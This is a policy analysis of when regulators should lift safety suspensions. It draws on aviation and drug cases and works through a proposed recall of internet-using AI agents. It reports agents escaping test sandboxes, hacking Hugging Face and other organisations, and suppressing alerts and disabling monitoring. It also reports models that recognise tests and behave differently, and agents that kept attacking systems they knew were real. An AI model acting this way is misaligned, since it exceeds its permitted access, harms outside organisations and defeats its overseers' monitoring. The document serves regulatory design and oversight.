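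The FAA often lets Boeing's own engineers approve parts of a design. For the 737 MAX's return to service, it made every finding itself, which took more than 60,000 hours of staff time. It also appointed a board of experts, some from NASA and the Air Force, who had not been involved in approving the original aircraft. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency dealt with all the board's recommendations on the aircraft's return before it lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020. Airlines still had to make the changes to each aircraft, test its sensors and train the pilots before flying it.

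The European regulator, EASA, set its own conditions within days of the grounding. According to Wings Magazine, it wanted the accidents "sufficiently understood", the design changes approved and made mandatory, the crews trained, and its own wider design review completed. EASA had reason to look beyond MCAS. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that when the agency first accepted the aircraft, nobody had properly flagged MCAS to it as new or critical.

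The wider review was worth doing. When EASA's pilots flew failure scenarios in a simulator, some results differed from Boeing's documents. EASA found no unsafe condition in those scenarios, but other simulator tests led it to prohibit a type of high-precision approach that the FAA still allowed. Canada spent over 15,000 hours on its review, according to Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return* (2021). Canada added a procedure for silencing a false stall warning, with coloured caps to help pilots find the right circuit breakers. The aircraft returned to service in Canada on January 20, 2021 and in Europe a week later.

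These reviews were not fully independent, because all the regulators worked from the same Boeing data and an error in it could have misled them all. EASA's simulator sessions were valuable because they produced new evidence. A second AI regulator should likewise run its own tests instead of reviewing the developer's results.

Regulators also disagreed about how much they had to know before lifting the grounding. EASA lifted its grounding while the Ethiopian investigation was still open, because the interim report explained the technical causes well enough. China wanted clear conclusions from both investigations, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Boeing 737 Max With Airworthiness Directive*. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023, weeks after the Ethiopian investigators published their final report. Trade disputes with the United States may have contributed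 to the delay. The extra two years probably added little safety, because the main repairs had been ready since 2020.

### The Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 returned to service before anyone knew why its batteries had failed. On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later another overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded U.S. 787s that day, and other countries grounded theirs.

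American investigators concluded in the NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* that a short circuit inside one cell set off the Boston fire by overheating the cells around it. They found manufacturing flaws that could cause a short circuit, such as stray debris, but could not prove what caused this one. Japan's investigators could not find the root cause of the second failure either, according to Reuters' *Lack of appropriate tests may have caused Dreamliner battery overheating* (2014).

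NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes three layers of protection in the Boeing 787 battery modification that the FAA approved in April 2013. Changes to the cells and their charging made a single failure less likely. Insulation between the cells made it harder for heat to spread. The third layer, in case the first two failed, was a sealed steel enclosure around the battery, with a titanium duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. Los Angeles Times' *FAA approves fix for Boeing 787 battery* reports that no modified 787 could fly until the FAA had approved the work on it.

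The enclosure did not depend on any theory of the cause. Norihiro Goto, the head of Japan's safety board, told reporters, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution" (quoted by Negroni). A cell had already failed in a third 787, in January 2014, while it was parked at Tokyo's Narita airport. The fault was evidently still there, but the containment worked and the smoke went outside as intended.

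AI developers can sometimes contain a fault in the same way. A shopping agent that cannot spend more than $50 without its user's approval can do only limited damage per purchase, no matter which fault makes it obey a criminal. Containment is harder when the harm leaves by the same route as the useful work. An agent that answers strangers' emails has to be able to send messages out, so it cannot be sealed off like a battery that works inside a steel box.

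### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, returned to the market even though its danger had been neither fixed nor contained. The FDA approved this multiple sclerosis drug in November 2004. Its makers withdrew it the following February, after patients in trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reports three cases and two deaths, and says the drug was about twice as effective as its rivals at preventing relapses. Many patients knew of the risk and still wanted the drug back.

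The FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market on June 5, 2006, with restrictions. According to FDA's *Natalizumab* (2006), the drug was for patients whom other treatments had failed or harmed, and they could not take it with other drugs that alter the immune system. Doctors, infusion centres and their pharmacies had to register before they could prescribe or supply it. Doctors also had to watch for symptoms of PML and stop treatment at the first sign. The FDA allowed the drug back although the risk of PML "cannot be precisely estimated", as MDedge put it. The three cases among about 3,100 trial patients are consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

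Later data narrowed that range. In 2012 Bloomgren and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 212 of about 99,600 treated patients had developed PML, or 2.1 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for patients who had antibodies to the virus that causes PML, had taken other immune-suppressing drugs before, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. For patients without the antibodies, the risk was below 0.1 per 1,000. A blood test could therefore identify many patients who could take the drug fairly safely.

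The monitoring turned out to be a better safeguard than the ban on combining drugs, which relied on a first guess about who was at risk. From 2008, doctors also found PML in patients taking natalizumab alone.

A restricted return of this kind is easiest to defend when the people who take the risk have agreed to it and also get the benefit, as with a patient with multiple sclerosis. An image generator whose victims are strangers to its users does not meet this condition, however carefully the developer registers those users.

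### How many clean trials are enough

A regulator who wants proof of a low risk needs to know how many trials to ask for. Let *r* be the chance of an incident in one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that *n* tasks in a row are free of incidents is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*,

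because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean tasks show that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million clean tasks. If one incident occurs along the way, the number rises to about 47 million, and with two it is about 63 million.

A laboratory that runs 100,000 tests a day would take 300 days to reach 30 million. Testers can save time by concentrating on the dangerous situations. If, for example, one task in 1,000 exposes a shopping agent to a hidden instruction, the agent meets the overall limit by obeying fewer than one in 10,000 of those instructions, and 30,000 clean tests would show that. But criminals keep trying attacks until one works and then use it repeatedly, so the real failure rate could be much higher than testers estimate.

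A large number of trials also doesn't help if the trials don't resemble actual use. Before regulators approved the 787, Boeing predicted that a battery cell would release gas about once in 10 million flight hours, based on about 14,000 industrial cells that had never failed. Each aircraft had two batteries of eight cells, so the industrial cells would have needed to run continuously for about four years without a failure to support that figure. That is possible, but the NTSB found no analysis of whether they had worked in similar conditions. Two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of that would have been less than one in 70,000.

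### Returning in stages

Live use can supply 30 million tasks quickly, but it exposes people to the fault if the repair has failed. A staged return limits how many people are exposed. In this hypothetical example, a class of systems normally carries out 10 million tasks a week, and each stage lasts three weeks.

| Share of normal use | Tasks in the stage | Upper bound on the rate if there has been no incident so far |
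|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 3 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 100% | 30 million | 1 in 11 million |

Suppose the repair has failed and the true rate is one in 100,000. A full return would cause about 100 incidents in the first week. At 1% of normal use, there would be about one a week, and the chance of three weeks without any would be only 5%. The regulator would almost certainly find out before most users came back.

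Officials should decide beforehand how to respond to a single incident. A system with a true rate of one incident per 100 million tasks, a tenth of the limit, still has about a 28% chance of at least one incident over the three stages. An automatic ban after one incident could therefore suspend a system again even though it is well within the limit. The regulator could instead investigate the incident and extend the last stage until the total across all three stages reaches 47 million tasks.

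The first users should be people whose losses the developer can repay, and the first tasks should be reversible. Small purchases are a better start than house deposits. Staging does not suit a fault that could cause a catastrophe, because even one incident would be unacceptable, whatever the regulator learned from it. For such a fault, the regulator has to rely on understanding the cause and on containment.

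### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Tests can also mislead because a system may behave differently outside them. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn similar behaviour in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

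If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 10% count as evidence. Thirty million clean tests then count as three million, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10 million to one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the regulator can learn nothing from a perfect score about how the model behaves elsewhere. The regulator will seldom know what percentage of tests the model recognises.

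Even a system that cannot recognise a test can pass one that differs from real use. In 2006 the maker of the 787's batteries drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and the neighbouring cells did not release gas. But the battery lacked the ground wire it would have on an aircraft. JTSB (2014) reported that when testers repeated the experiment with the ground wire attached, the battery overheated uncontrollably.

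Testers should use the exact version that will go on sale, with the same tools, safeguards and permissions. They can replay tasks from real users, with private details removed, and compare the results with those of obvious tests. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the good scores. A staged return also helps because the tasks are real, but a model might behave better during it if it detects that it is still being evaluated, so monitoring should continue after the last stage.

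### The duty to lift in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Secretary to lift an order, or any part of it, once the developer has met the stated criteria or the imminent risk has gone. If a model were safe for hospitals but not yet for the public, the Secretary would have to let hospitals use it. A developer could also use this rule to ask for a staged return.

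The Secretary would have to answer a developer's application within 14 days and give written reasons. After a denial, the Secretary could reject another application without a full review unless it relied largely on new evidence. The bill does not specify what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline. Letting the system return to use automatically would be dangerous, so a better remedy would be to let a judge order the Secretary to answer within a few days.

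Fourteen days is long enough to check records and repeat 30,000 tests, but not to gather three weeks of live data. The criteria should therefore specify evidence the developer can finish collecting before applying to have the ban lifted. "Pass these tests, run by an approved laboratory" would suit the deadline better than "show that the model is safe", which would lead to an argument.

The duty to lift a provisional order can put the public at risk if the order's criteria miss the real fault. The Secretary must state those criteria in the order, perhaps before anyone knows the cause of the incident. If the developer meets them, the Secretary must lift the order even if the fault remains, and could issue another provisional order only on materially different facts. Proof that the repair had failed would probably qualify, but the model might be back in use by then. Early criteria should therefore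 include containment and monitoring, which are useful whatever the cause. The final order would state its own criteria, so the Secretary could correct earlier mistakes. But the Secretary could also use it to demand more from a developer that had nearly met the original criteria, so the final order should explain any change.

The Secretary who imposed the order would also decide whether to lift it, and would not have to consult anyone outside the department. A board like the one that reviewed the 737 MAX could publish its view of the evidence within the 14 days, which would make an unreasonable decision harder to defend.

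### Whether companies without the fault should return first

A moratorium will suspend some products that never had the fault. Their makers have nothing to repair, so the regulator should ask them only for evidence that the fault is absent. Letting these products return early also gives users a safer substitute while other makers repair theirs.

A quick test can be enough for this. Suppose there is a 38% chance that a given product has the fault, and a test catches 90% of faulty products and passes 95% of sound ones. These figures are illustrative. After a pass, the chance of a fault is

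(0.38 × 0.10) / (0.38 × 0.10 + 0.62 × 0.95) ≈ 6%.

In the earlier worked example, suspension was worthwhile only if the chance that the product was faulty exceeded one third, so this product should return. That result depends on the test catching 90% of faulty products. If it catches only a third of them, the chance that a product is faulty after passing is still about 30%, and the regulator should look for a better test.

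The order of testing can be unfair even if the test is good. If a laboratory can examine five products a week, the developer of the thirtieth waits six weeks. Large companies will probably have their paperwork ready first, so testing in order of application would favour them. The regulator could instead start with small developers with only one product, since they are the least able to survive the wait, and draw lots among the rest.

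If the company that had the incident passes the same test as its rivals, there is no safety reason to ban it for longer. It would object that they were taking its customers, and fines are a better way to punish it. The exception is a company that hid evidence, which may have to wait while someone independent repeats its tests.

### Conditions unrelated to the incident

Investigators often find problems that played no part in the incident. During the 737 MAX review, they found that some wires to the tail ran too close together, so a single failure could have moved the tail without a command. Neither crash involved the wiring, but regulators still required airlines to separate the wires before the aircraft flew again. The requirement was legitimate because the danger alone was serious enough to justify grounding the aircraft.

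EASA let the aircraft return before lesser problems were resolved, and agreed a list of later actions with Boeing, including a study of the cockpit warnings within 12 months. It would be sensible for AI regulators to do the same. If a defect would not justify a new suspension, it should not prolong the existing one, and the developer can have a separate deadline for fixing it.

Improvements deferred until after a ban is lifted need firm dates. EASA tied a sensor system improvement to the approval of a later model, the 737-10, which regulators had still not approved at the end of 2025. A calendar date with a penalty for missing it would have been harder to put off.

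Some officials will want to use a suspension to get commitments they could not get otherwise, and where there is no general AI law, this may be their only chance. The commitments may be good, but a company losing revenue every day will agree to almost anything, and its users lose the service while the two sides bargain.

A condition is related if it would reduce the chance or the harm of a recurrence. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, which passes this test, and computing power for joint research, which mostly does not. The FRONTIER Act would limit unrelated demands, since the Secretary could not keep an order in force once the imminent risk had gone. A company could still offer more than the law requires in the hope of a quicker decision. Publishing every commitment with the decision to lift the ban would at least let outsiders see what the company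 had agreed to.

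## A worked design for AI agents that act on the internet

In October 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called for a recall of every open-ended AI agent with internet access. By then, agents made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. No government appears to have ordered such a recall by early December, so the proposal is a good case for trying out the whole procedure.

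### What the agents did

The most serious known incident is still the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a hacking test and went looking for the answers. Over a few days in July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. By July 19 they had also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company says the agents did not affect its products or its customers' data. In late May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what was happening.

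Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, the earliest in April, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, it did. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, malicious software Claude published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. None of the three organisations had noticed. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports a later disclosure about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

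Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, as Soares reported. Ynetnews also notes that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, which OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters reported it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes milder incidents from the same summer. Some agents found keys to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

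The totals are harder to interpret. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents across several companies, most with no known harm. To calculate a rate, a regulator would need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out and what counted as an incident. The series of disclosures does not show that agents were getting worse, because OpenAI and Anthropic only began searching their records in the second half of July, and some of what they found dated from the spring.

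### The two training pauses

OpenAI responded to the break-in by halting part of its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued, and that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI moved risky work into more isolated environments and required monitoring whenever its strongest models used tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

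Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Toner takes pacing AI development to mean that labs give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Axios added that there was no guarantee they would.

The new safeguards soon failed, though on a small scale. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced a second pause late that month and resumed training on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Later in October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research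 said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI decided for itself when to end each pause. It commissioned an outside review of the Hugging Face incident from METR and Redwood, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13. That period leaves out the warning signs in May and June. A regulator could have given the reviewers the whole record.

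Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. By the start of September it had resumed most of the work it had paused, under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16.

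In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He alleges further attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases that hold health information. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court. The two sides' accounts differ on at least one point, since Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI wrote in its own report that it learned from an internal alert.

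OpenAI told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab has found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each defendant, though they could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to customers separately. The order would matter more than the penalties, because if the court accepts Bonta's argument that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, California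 could change what happens inside an AI company without an AI law. Getting the order would take a trial or a settlement, so it would not help in the first weeks after an incident.

### For and against a recall

Marcus compares agents to cars with defective brakes, which should stay off the market until somebody can fix them. He was writing after a newspaper reported another incident at Anthropic. The same problem had now appeared at a second company, and he took this as proof that the current generation of agents cannot be trusted. He dismissed the Trump administration's request for more disclosure as far too weak. President Trump had told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because he thought others wanted to stop its progress while it was ahead of China. In late November, Marcus (2026) complained in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*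 that chief executives with large financial interests were still deciding what to release.

The record supports Marcus on several questions a regulator has to ask. AI systems clearly caused the break-ins. The failures recurred, and at OpenAI they recurred even after a pause and new safeguards. The known damage was modest, but agents with the same abilities could have done much worse in a hospital's network than they did at Hugging Face.

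The best argument against a recall is that nobody has shown the fault in the products on sale. The agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports were running without the usual safeguards. OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. A prototype that crashed through a test-track fence with its safety systems off might be a closer comparison than defective brakes.

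Both of those claims come from the companies, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. Suppose that one test run in 1,000 led to a break-in. With the safeguards on, the rate would be one in 100,000, and agents that did 10 million such tasks a week would still cause 100 break-ins. The real number should be much lower because few customers ask an agent to hack anything, but it has to be measured. Worryingly, Axios reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it access in a test.

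It is also unclear whether the companies' agents share a fault. OpenAI traced its incident partly to training that had reinforced cheating, and to agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure, since it had told Claude that everything in reach was a simulation. But Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking one company even after recognising that its systems were real, while a newer research model stopped when it realised this. In a later simulation of one of the incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still "at concerning rates". The two models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether they would do the same on real systems. This evidence makes it plausible, but does not establish, that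 the agents share a tendency to go beyond permitted limits to finish a task.

Another objection is that the recall has no clear end. Marcus wants agents off the market until they are fixed, but if each new model still misbehaves, only less often than the last, companies and officials could argue for years about whether that counts as fixed. He was more specific in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, where he proposed requiring companies to monitor their agents and make sure their sandboxes (sealed test environments) work. Those requirements would make good conditions for lifting the recall, but they would also be good rules for a regulator to impose without one.

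### Two draft orders

In every incident above that is described in enough detail to judge, the agent used passwords or keys, or changed something on a system outside its own organisation. None of the harm came from an agent that only read web pages. This suggests a much narrower class than the one Marcus proposed. The table sets out a hypothetical order for each class.

| | Broad order: recall all internet agents | Narrow order: suspend unapproved actions |
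|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents from three companies entered outside systems, and nobody has shown that products on sale lack the fault | The same incidents, plus the finding that the agents used credentials or changed outside systems |
| Boundary | Every general-purpose agent that can reach the internet | Every agent that can use credentials, or change a system its operator does not control, without a person approving each action |
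| Exemptions | Named safety researchers in sealed environments; listed network defenders; tasks whose loss could hurt people within a week | The same, plus agents that use credentials only on their operator's own systems |
| Term | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time on a fresh finding | The same, but a product may return as soon as its approval step passes a test |
| Fallback | Chatbots without internet access, ordinary software or staff | The same agent, with a person approving each action |
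| Lifting conditions | Outside testers find no unauthorised action in 300,000 realistic tasks, and staff catch staged escapes within 30 minutes | Outside testers fail to get an agent past the approval step in 3,000 varied attempts, and staff catch staged escapes within 30 minutes |

The two test numbers follow from the rule that *n* clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/*n*. The broad order requires a rate below one in 100,000 because nobody would check the agents' actions after they returned. The narrow order can allow a rate of one in 1,000 for the approval step, since an agent would have to attempt something harmful and also get past that step. Both figures are illustrative.

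Officials would have trouble finding a law that authorizes either order. Neither US export controls nor the two House bills suit an order that covers a whole class of systems. The European Commission could ask providers to restrict models on the market, but it would first have to explain why evidence from tests applies to the products.

A developer of a hosted agent could comply with the narrow order by changing its software, without withdrawing the product. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks already limit their own agents in similar ways, by restricting the agents' credentials, keeping passwords out of their reach and limiting how long they can work. The banks are also preparing backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down. The article shows that such limits are practical, but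 it relies on unnamed sources and gives no results, so it doesn't show that they work.

The narrow order has two weaknesses. First, the summer's incidents happened because agents got around barriers, and they could get around an approval step too. The approval step should therefore run in separate software that holds the passwords and releases one only after a person agrees. An agent that already has the passwords should count as inside the suspended class, even if it has instructions to ask permission.

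Second, people may approve everything without reading it, particularly if an agent asks 200 times a day. The FAA similarly relied on an untested assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond. The developer can easily test whether users read the requests by mixing in a few harmless but clearly improper ones and counting how many users reject. If users approve most of them, the product should stay suspended.

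Neither order would reach a person who runs a downloaded agent at home. The broad order might push more people towards such agents than the narrow one, which would still let people use an agent for most of what they do now.

### Running the decision rule

The decision rule is to suspend while *p* × *h* × *e* is greater than *c* + *s*. For the narrow order, assume a 38% chance that agents on sale share the fault (*p*), and harm of $50 million a week if they do (*h*). The order removes half of that harm (*e*), costs users and companies $2 million a week (*c*) and causes $0.5 million of substitution harm (*s*). All of these numbers are illustrative. The order then prevents

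0.38 × 50 × 0.5 = $9.5 million

of expected harm a week, against a cost of 2 + 0.5 = $2.5 million. It passes easily, with a net benefit of $7 million a week.

The broad order uses the figures from the first example of the rule, in which a suspension removed 60% of the harm and had a total cost of $10 million a week. It prevents $11.4 million of harm, so it also passes, but its net benefit is only $1.4 million. Compared with the narrow order, it prevents another $1.9 million of harm and costs another $7.5 million. Being more certain about the fault would not change the ranking, because even if *p* were 1, the narrow order would save a net $22.5 million a week and the broad one $20 million.

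Other changes would reverse the choice:

| Change to the assumptions | Net benefit of the narrow order per week | Net benefit of the broad order per week | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.0 million | $1.4 million | Narrow |
| Chance of a shared fault falls to 8% | −$0.5 million | −$7.6 million | Neither |
| Weekly harm falls to $10 million | −$0.6 million | −$7.7 million | Neither |
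| Weekly harm rises to $250 million | $45.0 million | $47.0 million | Broad |
| Approval removes only 15% of the harm | $0.4 million | $1.4 million | Broad |
| Approval costs users $10 million a week, not $2 million | −$1.0 million | $1.4 million | Broad |

With the other numbers unchanged, the narrow order is worthwhile if *p* is above 10%, or if *h* is above about $13 million. The broad order is better than the narrow one if approval removes less than about a fifth of the harm, or if *h* is above about $197 million. Someone who believes that agents could soon cause a disaster, and that a recall would prevent more of the harm than an approval step would, may therefore reasonably prefer Marcus's proposal.

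The harm figure is the weakest of these assumptions. The companies' reports describe stolen credentials, a few hundred rows of data and a lot of cleanup, which probably falls far short of $50 million a week. The figure has to estimate the harm that agents on sale might do next, and the tests so far provide little evidence about that. A regulator could learn more within days by repeating those tests in a sealed environment on the products with their safeguards on. The narrow order should start at once if the products fail, because *p* would then be higher. If they pass by a wide margin, the regulator may need neither order.

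### The incidents that began in testing

A more basic problem with both draft orders is that they cover products, but the break-ins at Hugging Face, at the three organisations in Anthropic's July report and at the three companies in Google's disclosure all began in tests. If nine tenths of the $50 million of weekly harm comes from testing, the narrow order would remove only 5% of the total and prevent less than $1 million a week at a cost of $2.5 million, and the broad order would do even worse.

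A regulator who wants to prevent another such incident therefore needs rules for testing as well. Few laws include them, and of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act would expressly let officials restrict development and internal use. European reporting duties may already cover some tests, since Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a test escape in May.

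Banning the tests would be a mistake, because developers use them to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. An order could instead let testing continue on four conditions:

- Before a test starts, someone outside the team confirms that the agents have no route to the internet, or lists the outside systems they may use.
- Monitoring runs during the test and not only afterwards, on machines that the agents cannot reach.
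- A named person on duty has the authority to stop the test, and does so within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless it proves false.
- The company tells the regulator and the affected organisation within 72 hours if an agent enters an outside system.

The companies' own findings support most of this. Anthropic concluded that checking the connections beforehand and watching the records live would have exposed its problem sooner. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using hindsight about this incident. Monitoring can also fail if agents tamper with it. Boone reports Bonta's statement that, according to OpenAI's October disclosure, agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off.

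If the four conditions would remove half of the $45 million of weekly harm from testing, they would prevent an expected $8.6 million or so a week, even with *p* at 0.38, which is cautious given that the fault has already appeared in tests. Imposing them on the whole industry would be worthwhile if they cost less than that in staff, computing power and delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have already paid for some of these measures voluntarily, so their extra cost may be small. The extra cost would be larger for a small developer with no security team on duty at night, and the regulator might let such a developer use a shared testing laboratory.

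An order on testing should also specify who can restart work after a serious escape. OpenAI resumed some of its research in August on its own judgement, and in September another of its models reached the internet. An outside reviewer with access to the full record might have found the configuration error before that happened, and a review of a few days would have added little to a pause that had already lasted two weeks.
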